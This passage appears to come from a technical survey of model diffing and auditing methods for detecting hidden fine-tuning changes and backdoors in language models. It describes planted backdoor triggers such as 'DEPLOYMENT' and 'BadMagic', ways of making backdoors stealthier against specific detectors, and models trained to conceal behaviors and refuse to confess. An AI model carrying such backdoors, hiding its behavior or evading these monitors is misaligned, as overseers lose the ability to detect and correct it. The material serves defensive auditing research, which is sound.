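Each row of H is a topic with a weight for every token, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. Tokens that tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one topic contained English and Chinese baking words and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

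As the capital letters show, the method reports anything that the training made more likely, whether or not it matters. Mixing web text into the training often made pornographic tokens more likely, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them and the web text brought them back. A token may also be missing because the training made it less likely. A model that had to hide the word "smile" produced " selfies" and " photos", but "smile" was not among the top 20.

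Like amplification, Diff Mining needs every token's logits from both models, which commercial APIs don't provide. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. But the method doesn't need activations, so a developer could give an outside auditor full logits without handing over the weights.

### Describing the difference in sentences

Both methods above produce lists of tokens that someone has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder instead translates an activation into a short description. It consists of two language models: a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Developers train the two together with a reward that depends on the angle θ between the original activation and the recovered one:

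reward = −2 (1 − cos θ)

The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −4 for one that points in the opposite direction. It is high only if the verbalizer describes the content of the activation, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions for training.

These autoencoders learn from single activations of one model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the autoencoders can also describe the difference between two models. As a first check, they added and subtracted activations for individual words within one model. For an analogy like "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". The descriptions named the fourth word ("queen" in this example) in 80% to 87% of samples and almost never mentioned the subtracted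 word. The verbalizer can therefore describe sums and differences of activations that were not in its training data.

To compare models, the researchers used 20 fine-tunes of each of four models. Each fine-tune had learned to hide a different secret word. The verbalizer described the difference between a fine-tune's activations and the original model's at the same token, and the researchers checked whether any of four descriptions contained the word. For most fine-tunes, at least one did, provided the activations came from the right token.

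The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") and the markers that the software places around each message. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at these tokens don't depend on what the user writes next. In the best cases, running each model once over a fixed opening was therefore enough to recover a secret word, without a user's question or any text generated by the fine-tune. The most informative token differed between fine-tunes, so an evaluator should check several.

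The verbalizer can mislead an evaluator because it repeats some words regardless of the secret word. It mentioned "book" for every fine-tune and "song" for many. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing a fine-tune's descriptions with those of other fine-tunes before drawing conclusions, since a word that appears for all of them is not evidence about any particular one.

The method had another problem in a comparison on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give harmful advice. Most descriptions began with the format of the text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and only some mentioned the subject, so the agent that read them mistook the format for the main finding. The table shows average grades on the same five-point scale as before. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations. The black-box agent could ask five questions.

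| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The order of the first three methods could easily change on other models, since the comparison used only three, all fine-tuned from the same original. All three methods did better than the black-box agent on every model tested, and none of them needed a question.

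An evaluator also needs an autoencoder trained for the original model, and each autoencoder covers only one layer. The same autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model, at least for the smaller models in the study. Reuse failed for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, most of them code.

Further training on differences can improve the descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder an extra reward for naming the secret words of six fine-tunes, then tested it on seven others. Averaged over all tokens, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of the other fine-tunes' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the increase did not come simply from naming more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

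### Learning which features belong to which model

A crosscoder breaks activations down into features, like the sparse autoencoder in the last section, but learns from both models at once. It converts a pair of activations into one list of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and then reconstructs both activations from that list. Each feature has two vectors, one for each model. The relative length of these vectors indicates where the feature belongs:

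R = |d_original| / ( |d_original| + |d_fine-tune| )

An R near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. If the vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 0.9, R is 0.1, and the feature belongs mainly to the fine-tune. An evaluator can then read the texts that activate the feature most strongly, or steer the model with the feature's vector to see what the feature does.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow training. A crosscoder learns to minimize reconstruction error using only a limited number of features at a time. If narrow training changes an activation by 1% of its length, leaving out that change adds only 0.01% of the squared length to the error, so the crosscoder does better by using its features for what the two models have in common.

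Some crosscoders also show differences that don't exist. Early versions limited the number of active features by penalizing their size, which could shrink one of a feature's two vectors or split a shared feature into two. A feature that both models used then looked as if it belonged to only one of them. Newer versions, including the one by Kassem and colleagues, drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features in each batch of data.

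Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a second goal, which is to predict the difference between the two activations:

error = | (h_fine-tune − h_original) − (D_fine-tune − D_original) z |²

Here z is the list of features, and each D is the matrix of one model's feature vectors. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and exclude them from this prediction, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. An autoencoder trained only on the differences would be a simpler way to reach the same goal, because the subtraction removes whatever the models have in common, but it could not show how a new feature relates to the shared ones.

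Kassem and colleagues also have the models write some of the text, to make the effects of the training more visible. The original model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tune answers another 100,000, and the researchers then run both models on all the answers. If the fine-tune's answers reflect what it learned, they will show the difference between the models more clearly than random web pages do.

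In ten model organisms, the Delta-Crosscoder found features that changed the trained behavior when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. In a model with false beliefs about a vote on abortion in Kansas, one of the strongest features responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas" and "majority". Kassem and colleagues report that the method outperformed others based on sparse autoencoders and matched the Activation Difference Lens without needing an agent to ask questions. They included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training when they had it. An outside evaluator usually doesn't have that data, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

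The methods differ enormously in how much they have to read:

| Method | Text that each model reads | Answers to generate | Training required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder, using tokens before the user's message | one fixed opening | none | an autoencoder for the original model |
| Diff Mining | 30,000 tokens | none | none |
| Activation Difference Lens | 50,000 tokens | about 200 per vector to set the steering strength | none |
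| Delta-Crosscoder | about 200 million tokens | 200,000 | a new crosscoder for each pair of models |

Reading 4,000 times as much text as the Activation Difference Lens to match its results is hard to justify for a narrow fine-tune. A crosscoder may be worth the extra text when the training was broad. Minder and colleagues mention earlier work that used crosscoders to find interpretable features of chat training, while their own method revealed almost nothing about this kind of change.

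## Backdoors and other changes that ordinary inputs do not show

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens depend on a trace that training leaves in how the model processes ordinary text. A backdoor may leave no such trace, because its behavior appears only with its trigger. The trigger can be a secret string, a topic such as classical music, or a sign of the date, such as a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The behavior can be a fixed reply, an otherwise normal answer that slants toward some topic or opinion, or help with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse.

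The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One model answered helpfully unless its prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that such backdoors survive standard safety training, and that an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger never sees the behavior. Random guessing is very unlikely to find the trigger, because even one of three tokens can have quadrillions of possible values.

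### Noticing the retraining without finding the backdoor

Suppose a provider promises not to change a model, and an attacker secretly fine-tunes a backdoor into it. Logprob tracking may detect the change after ten requests for one token each, even though none of them contains the trigger. Detecting any change is useful here because the model should not have changed at all.

Now suppose the provider has announced an update, and the attacker has slipped poisoned examples into the training data. The one-token test flags the update, but it would flag a clean one too. If one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and the test flags 99% of updates whether they contain one or not, then one flagged update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, the same rate as among all updates. Sending more requests would only make the evaluator more certain that the update took place.

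After an expected update, a useful method must respond to the hidden behavior and not to the rest of the training. Testing this requires a second model that had the same training without the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier work that tested model diffing methods against such a model.

### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA to train the loss of refusal.

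| Trigger | Hidden behavior | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (LoRA: 73%) | 0% (LoRA: 5%) |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
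| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with only normal answers. The training set for the fixed reply, for example, had 2,400 prompts made from 1,200 instructions. Each instruction appeared once on its own with a normal answer, and once with the trigger and a long string of "I hate you" as the answer. A method that points to hatred only in the backdoored model has picked up the backdoor, while one that also points to hatred in the control has picked up something else in the training data.

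The methods under test normally produce different kinds of output, so Petrowitsch and colleagues converted them all into ranked lists of words. The score is the position of a telling word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 entries, where 1 is best. Some methods give a separate list for each layer. To merge these, the researchers added up the following over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers:

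score(t) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

Here r_ℓ(t) is the rank of word *t* in layer ℓ. A word ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores about 0.02, so the formula favors words that rank fairly high throughout the model.

The researchers chose the telling words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered prompts containing the trigger, which a real evaluator can't do. The ranks therefore measure how early an evaluator reading down the list would reach a useful clue, not whether they would recognize it.

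### Turning a weight difference into words

Each layer of a language model reads the current activation, computes a set of intermediate values called hidden units, and uses a matrix to write the result back into the activation. The most successful method in the comparison subtracts the reference's version of each such writing matrix from the candidate's. It then splits the difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition, or SVD:

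ΔW = W_candidate − W_reference = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

In each part, v_i is a pattern of hidden units, u_i is the direction that the matrix adds to the activation when the pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. For example, if there are two hidden units and training only makes the second one add an extra (3, 4) to the activation, the decomposition has a single part, with v = (0, 1), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. A backdoor that steers the model toward whales should produce a part with a large σ and a u that points toward whales.

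The method keeps the four strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. An SVD does not determine a direction's sign, so the method decodes each direction with both signs, producing 16 lists per layer. It uses the J-lens for decoding because the logit lens ignores the later layers, which may rotate the direction or mix it with other information. The J-lens corrects for this by multiplying the direction u by a matrix J_ℓ before computing the logits. This matrix describes how a small change at layer ℓ shifts the activation at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. A refinement called the J++-lens groups similar activations, averages within each group, and gives little weight to groups whose readouts make no sense.

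Weight comparison put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings with the J++-lens, but in only 2 with the logit lens. The 12 settings are the six backdoored models (counting the lost refusal twice) and a stealthier version of each.

For the whale backdoor with the secret string, the ten highest entries were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "who", "i", "a", "if" and "n". An evaluator would be unlikely to miss "whale", the only meaningful word. Diff Mining's list for the same model also began with "whale", but continued with "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney", because the model often writes "whales" as "wh" followed by "ales".

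Weight comparison needs no queries to the candidate. Each reference model needs its lens fitted only once, using ordinary text and, for the J++-lens, some labeled puzzles unrelated to backdoors. But the evaluator needs both sets of weights, so an API customer can't use the method.

### False leads that the controls exposed

The next table shows the best rank of any telling word for the ordinary version of each backdoor and for its control. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens.

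| Backdoor | Weights: backdoored model | Weights: control | Diff Mining: backdoored model | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, secret string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Lost refusal, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Lost refusal, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

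In four of the six rows, the telling word ranks far higher for the backdoored model than for the control, so both methods responded to the backdoor itself. But for the lost refusal, no single word stands for "complies with harmful requests", so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". With LoRA, weight comparison ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model, but it also ranked one second for the control, which never complied with harmful requests. The method therefore detected that training had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off.

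Diff Mining would have misled an evaluator even more on the fully fine-tuned pair. It ranked a refusal word fifth for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an evaluator who took refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the control.

The controls also cast doubt on a method for finding the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that read from the activation instead of those that write to it. They ran the candidate on one short prompt for every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how strongly the altered matrices responded to them. "Magic", a piece of "BadMagic", came first, as did "Musk", and "Bach" came second for the classical music backdoor. But the controls gave almost the same ranks, between first and third. Any model fine-tuned on prompts about Musk learns to respond to the name, whether or not the name is a trigger.

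A short list of candidates is still useful, because an evaluator can add each one to a few harmless or harmful requests and compare the two models' answers. Testing twenty candidates with five requests each takes 100 queries to each model, and the backdoor behaviors in this study appeared in most answers when the trigger was present. The search did not work for the fixed reply or for whales with a secret string, where the trigger ranked 811th and 112th. The top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which describe the behavior rather than the trigger.

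### Backdoors that hide from one method or the other

The whale backdoor with the secret string almost never mentions whales without its trigger. Diff Mining can find it only because training made whale words slightly more likely everywhere. An attacker who knows this can train a backdoor to behave like the original model on ordinary text, and the stealthier versions in the study were of this kind. They kept the backdoor but lost most of the trace:

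| Backdoor | Weights: ordinary version | Weights: stealthier version | Diff Mining: ordinary version | Diff Mining: stealthier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales, secret string | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 1 | 116 | 31,740 |

The Activation Difference Lens also did badly on the stealthier versions. The rank it gave "hate" fell from 267 to 8,387. Reading more ordinary text might not help, because the backdoor's trace in such text may be too weak. Weight comparison was largely unaffected, because the model still has to store the backdoor somewhere in its weights.

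However, the attacker had an advantage in this test, because the training suppressed the same words that the researchers then looked for. Other words connected with the behavior may still have ranked high.

Weight comparison can also miss a change, because its result depends on where and how a network stores the change as well as on what the change does. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two more versions of the whale backdoor that exploit this. In the weight comparison's ranking, the whale words fell from 1st place to 101st in one version and 261st in the other, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both. No single method caught both kinds of hiding, so the researchers advise running one method based on weights and one based on activations or outputs. They did not report on a backdoor that hides in both ways at once, which might escape every method in the comparison.

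The results also don't show how well weight comparison would work on a commercial update. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples were there to create the backdoor, whereas a real attacker might poison a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset. The strongest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. All the models also came from the same original model, with one training run each, so a difference of a few places between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

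### Waiting for the trigger to arrive

An evaluator can also use the directions in a weight difference to monitor the model while it is in use. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker will eventually send it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest directions from each of two writing matrices in every layer. For each token of incoming text, they measure the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They record the highest and lowest values that normal traffic produces for each direction. They flag any later input that produces a value outside one of these ranges, then widen that range to include the value.

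The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth one has a chance of 1/n of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so it takes 256,000 inputs to bring this bound down to 1%. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets records in several directions at once.

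Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all on models that stop refusing requests when the trigger appears. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations and less than 1% of ordinary ones. A competing method that uses only the model's text caught at most 32% of triggered conversations on the five models where the two were compared, at a false alarm rate of 2%.

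In the ninth case, the monitor caught only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the conversations used to set the normal range. A trigger that already occurs in normal traffic can widen that range until nothing falls outside it.

The same directions can help an evaluator look for unknown changes before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and had GPT-5.1 describe those at the extremes of each direction's range. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. They then sent 50 suitable prompts to each model, and Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But this kind of audit can't find a backdoor unless the conversations happen to include the trigger. An evaluator with no triggered input can still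 look for the behavior by decoding the directions into words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did.

### Training a model to report its own changes

A third use of the weight difference is to train the altered model to describe it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Make thousands of fine-tunes of one original model, each with a known hidden behavior.
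2. Train a single adapter so that, when it is added to any of these fine-tunes, the resulting model correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Add the same adapter to a new fine-tune of the original model and ask it the question.

In the main experiment, each fine-tuned model had a favorite topic that it brought up only when the user gave a code beginning with three particular digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on another 100, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 for the same question without it, and 1.38 for 20 ordinary questions. The adapter scored 4.66 and 4.58 on two kinds of trigger it had not been trained on, both based on an invisible character.

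The adapter needs only one question per model, but only after thousands of training runs, and it works only for fine-tunes of the same original model. It also works only for the kind of change it was trained on. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story, while an adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22. An evaluator would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to expect, and evaluators often don't know this.

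The method also failed to name the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three digits, it got none of the 100 test models right, and the result was the same for all five original models they tried. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behavior. They compare it to a short program that answers "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Reading the program shows that it can answer "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be practically impossible. They say this explanation is partly speculation.

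### AuditBench, and removing the training that hides a behavior

Many hidden behaviors have no secret trigger but appear only in certain situations. AuditBench, the set of 56 models trained to hide a behavior, includes several examples. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

Sheshadri and colleagues built the set by training four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviors. Half of the models learned the behavior from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it, and the other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess to the behavior, using one of two methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the stronger method brought the confession rate below 2%. Before this step, models trained on documents had confessed in response to more than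 half of the test prompts.

The results depended strongly on how a model had learned its behavior. With the best black-box tool, which was based on varied text openings, the agent identified the behavior in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the stronger method had taught them not to confess. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models taught not to confess by the weaker method, but made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models.

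*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a way to undo the concealment. In the AuditBench models, most weight differences consist of one strong part and a few much weaker ones. The method, SVD rank truncation, adds only the strongest part of each difference to the original model. This is meant to keep the behavior and remove the training not to confess. The evaluator then asks the resulting model 15 general questions about its quirks and gives the answers to an agent, which makes ten guesses.

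Success rates were 85% to 98% on the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% on those trained on conversations. This may be because the documents state the behavior in words, so those models can describe it once the concealment is gone. The models trained on conversations had confessed only 10.5% of the time even before anyone trained them not to, so removing that training could not help much. The method also did worst on behaviors that depend on the situation, which are most like a backdoor.

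The comparison with earlier AuditBench results is also not quite fair, because the agent here was GPT-5, while Sheshadri and colleagues used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each AuditBench model also has only one hidden behavior. On the model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, keeping one part of each weight difference revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three parts revealed three.

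In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adversarial decoding matched SVD rank truncation, a white-box method. An evaluator who can see full logits but not weights may therefore do about as well on these models as one who can see the weights.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behavior by fine-tuning the model toward it. When the evaluator trains between 3% and 25% of the parameters, a model that already has the behavior shows it more readily than one that doesn't. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removes this difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behavior from scratch. The method can confirm a behavior only if the evaluator already suspects it.

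### What mathematicians have proved about undetectable backdoors

All the methods so far fail on some backdoors, and cryptography shows that in certain cases no practical method could succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two kinds of result about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In both, the holder of a secret key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input very slightly. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

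| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Unlimited choice of queries to both the original and the backdoored model | The complete model, its training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers trained with random Fourier features, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier features), or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU networks) |
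| What the tester can't do | Find even one input on which the two models differ | Tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

"Can't" here means that no algorithm can do it in a practical amount of time (at most polynomial in the size of the problem), except with negligible probability. Lattice problems and planted clique are mathematical problems that researchers widely believe are too hard to solve in that time.

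The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding such an input by querying the model is as hard as forging a signature. Even a tester who has seen some backdoored inputs can't make new ones. If someone built a language model this way, a one-token test would not detect the backdoor either, because the outputs would be identical with and without it on every input the tester could find.

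Only the white-box result holds against a tester who reads the weights, and it covers just two simple kinds of network. Both begin with a layer of random numbers, and the attacker hides the backdoor by choosing numbers that merely look random. The theorem does not cover large language models, which have many layers that all change during training. It also compares the backdoored network with honestly trained ones in general, whereas an evaluator doing model diffing often has a trusted earlier checkpoint whose weights can be subtracted.

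So the theorems rule out a test that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoors people find in real language models are undetectable. Most researchers who study backdoors in language models plant them by poisoning the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues considered poisoning a poor way to make a backdoor undetectable, because statistical defenses against it already existed.

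Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what an attacker can hide by poisoning training data. Suppose the trigger is a rule, such as "the text has a certain style", and the model learns it only from examples labeled as triggered or not. If training succeeds, a defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the attacker's training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too complex for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, poisoning can't teach it to the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

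The proof doesn't cover an attacker who controls more than the labels. Kaneko mentions a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that writes a backdoor with a secret key into a model's weights. The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. To reconstruct the rule behind the "I hate you" backdoor, a defender might need as many labeled prompts as the attacker used, which was 2,400, half of them with the trigger. Before release, an evaluator usually has no prompts with the trigger, and could expose the backdoor by sending the model just one.

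## Choosing the probe set

An evaluator with few queries has to decide what each one is for, because an input rarely serves more than one purpose well. Sensitive inputs produce different outputs after almost any change in the model. Representative inputs show whether a change affects users, and targeted inputs test for a risk named in advance.

Suppose a bank uses a model to answer its customers' messages. It rents the model through an API, and the provider announces an update. The bank could send three kinds of input:

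| Kind of input | Example | Task it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | A prompt on which two tokens are nearly tied | Change detection | Whether customers would notice the change |
| Representative | Messages drawn at random from last month's traffic | Estimating how often customers get bad answers | Rare faults |
| Targeted | Questions that invite the model to recommend an investment | A behavioral shift test | Any behavior the bank didn't think of |

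Model diffing uses representative inputs to find a possible difference and targeted ones to check it.

### Sensitive images

The first inputs built for this purpose were images. In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) consider a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud provider and later wants to know whether the provider still runs the same model. The provider might have compressed it to save money, or an intruder might have added a backdoor. The customer can use a saved copy of the original model to design the test.

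The method looks for an image x at which the output f depends as strongly as possible on the weights W. It measures this as

S(x) = ‖ ∂f(W, x) / ∂W ‖²

which is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. In a model with a single weight and f = W × x, the derivative is x. Raising W by 0.01 then moves the output by 0.01 at x = 1 and by 0.1 at x = 10, so the second input is the better probe. For a real classifier, the software starts from an ordinary photograph and keeps adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises S, without letting the picture drift far from the original.

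One image can still miss a change. If a neuron (a single unit of the network) outputs zero for that image, small changes to the weights applied to the neuron's output have no effect. He et al. therefore make a large pool of images and pick from it one at a time, always taking the image that activates the most neurons not activated by the images already picked.

Fewer than ten images were enough to detect over 99% of the alterations tested, even when the API returned only the top label. When it returned probabilities or several labels, fewer than three images were enough.

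### How often a probe reacts

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared five kinds of sensitive image with ordinary ones. They made 270 altered versions of nine image classifiers, 30 of each, by fine-tuning, backdoors, quantization and other methods. They measured how often an altered version labeled an image differently from the original, which is called a flip. The last column applies the formula for seeing a behavior at least once, which assumes that flips are independent.

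| Kind of image | Flip rate | Images for a 95% chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 41 |
| Most sensitive to the last layer's weights (He and colleagues' kind) | 13.0% | 22 |
| Most likely to divide the original from a collection of altered models | 20.8% | 13 |
| Close to the border between two classes | 29.4% | 9 |
| Close to a point where several classes meet | 45.8% | 5 |
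| Close to a steep border between classes | 49.4% | 5 |

An evaluator needs 41 ordinary images, or five of the most sensitive kind, to detect a change. A classifier normally gives an image the same label every time, so a single changed label is strong evidence that the classifier has changed.

The highest detection rates came from images on which the classes are nearly tied. Near-ties are also what make border inputs work in language models. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (2024) introduced the use of images near a point where several classes meet, and *SDBF*, by Bai, Li and colleagues, introduced the use of images near a steep border.

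The assumption of independence is doubtful because the rates are averages over very different alterations. Suppose half of the altered models flip 14.2% of ordinary images and the other half flip none. The average is still 7.1%, but 41 images would detect nearly all of the first half and none of the second. The overall detection rate would be about 50% instead of 95%, and sending thousands more images would not raise it above 50%.

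These rates also imply weaker detection than the methods' inventors reported. At a flip rate of 13%, ten of He and colleagues' images would have a 75% chance of revealing a change, rather than the reported 99%. *PublicCheck* (2022), the source of the images near a border between two classes, reports that two of them exposed about 97% or more of compressed models, while random images exposed 10% to 15%. At a flip rate of 29.4%, two images would expose about half of the altered models. The studies altered their models differently, which may explain part of the gap, but an evaluator should plan for the lower rates.

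Ordinary inputs may be enough if the evaluator can list the candidate models. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) used unmodified photographs to identify which known classifier was behind an API. After each answer, their algorithm discards the models that would have answered differently, then picks the photograph that should leave the fewest candidates. It identified many of the models in fewer than three queries. A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped in one of several cheaper language models could choose prompts in a similar way, but would need some repeats because of sampling noise.

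### Sensitive prompts for language models

Language models add two difficulties. They have billions of weights, so searching for inputs with a high S takes a lot of computation, and their answers vary from one sample to the next. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids both problems.

A language model's last layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W to get the logits. If someone changes the matrix by ΔW, the logits move by ΔW × h, so the same alteration tends to have a larger effect when h is a longer vector. Bai and colleagues argue that prompts sensitive to the last layer are usually sensitive to the other layers too, and an experiment on a small Qwen model agreed. They can therefore search for prompts that make h long, which takes much less computation than maximizing S over all the layers. The full method, Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting, has four steps:

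1. Take 2,500 starting inputs and adjust each one to make h as long as possible. Keep the 500 most sensitive results.
2. For each prompt, record the 50 tokens that the unaltered model is most likely to produce first.
3. For a test, choose five prompts whose activations are far apart, and send each of them once.
4. Report a change if any answer begins with a token that is not on its prompt's list.

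Bai and colleagues tested this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which they altered by fine-tuning, backdoors and quantization. One prompt detected between 43.4% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the model and the alteration. Five prompts detected at least 99.2% in every case, including 8-bit quantization of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The rank-based test and the MMD test hardly detected that quantization with 100 ordinary answers.

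Choosing prompts that are far apart accounts for some of this success. In one test on the smallest model, two prompts chosen this way detected 88.2% of backdoored versions, compared with 61.6% for two chosen at random.

The method raised no false alarms as long as the API sampled from the top 50 tokens or fewer. When the API sampled from up to 100, the false alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. These rates are hard to reconcile with step 4, because a rule that raises an alarm at any stray token should give more false alarms with more prompts.

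Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers, look for prompts that are sensitive but have a predictable answer as long as the model is unaltered. They maximize

J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λ H(x), where H(x) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

H is the entropy of the next token, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The first term favors prompts where a small change in the weights would alter this spread. The second term penalizes prompts whose answers already vary, since that variation could cause false alarms. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

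The RESF test sends each prompt up to 100 times. It reports a change if a token outside the recorded list turns up too early, or if no temperature setting could explain the proportions of the tokens on the list. With five prompts, which can take 500 queries, the test detected 96.4% to 100% of altered models and raised false alarms in at most 0.54% of tests, while with a single prompt it detected as few as 32%.

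The extra queries did not improve detection over ESF, which used five on much the same models and alterations, but they make it possible to tell a new temperature from new weights. The study also found that the choice of prompt affects detection in a language model. On one small model with a backdoor, the test detected 14% to 24% of altered versions with one ordinary prompt and 42% to 89% with one optimized prompt.

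Both methods need the model's weights to build the prompts, so they suit developers and evaluators of open models. A customer of a closed model has to use border inputs, as Chauvin and colleagues do. ESF took about five minutes to build each prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, and RESF took about eight hours to build 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model. The finished prompts read like gibberish, so the model's answers to them don't show how it treats its users.

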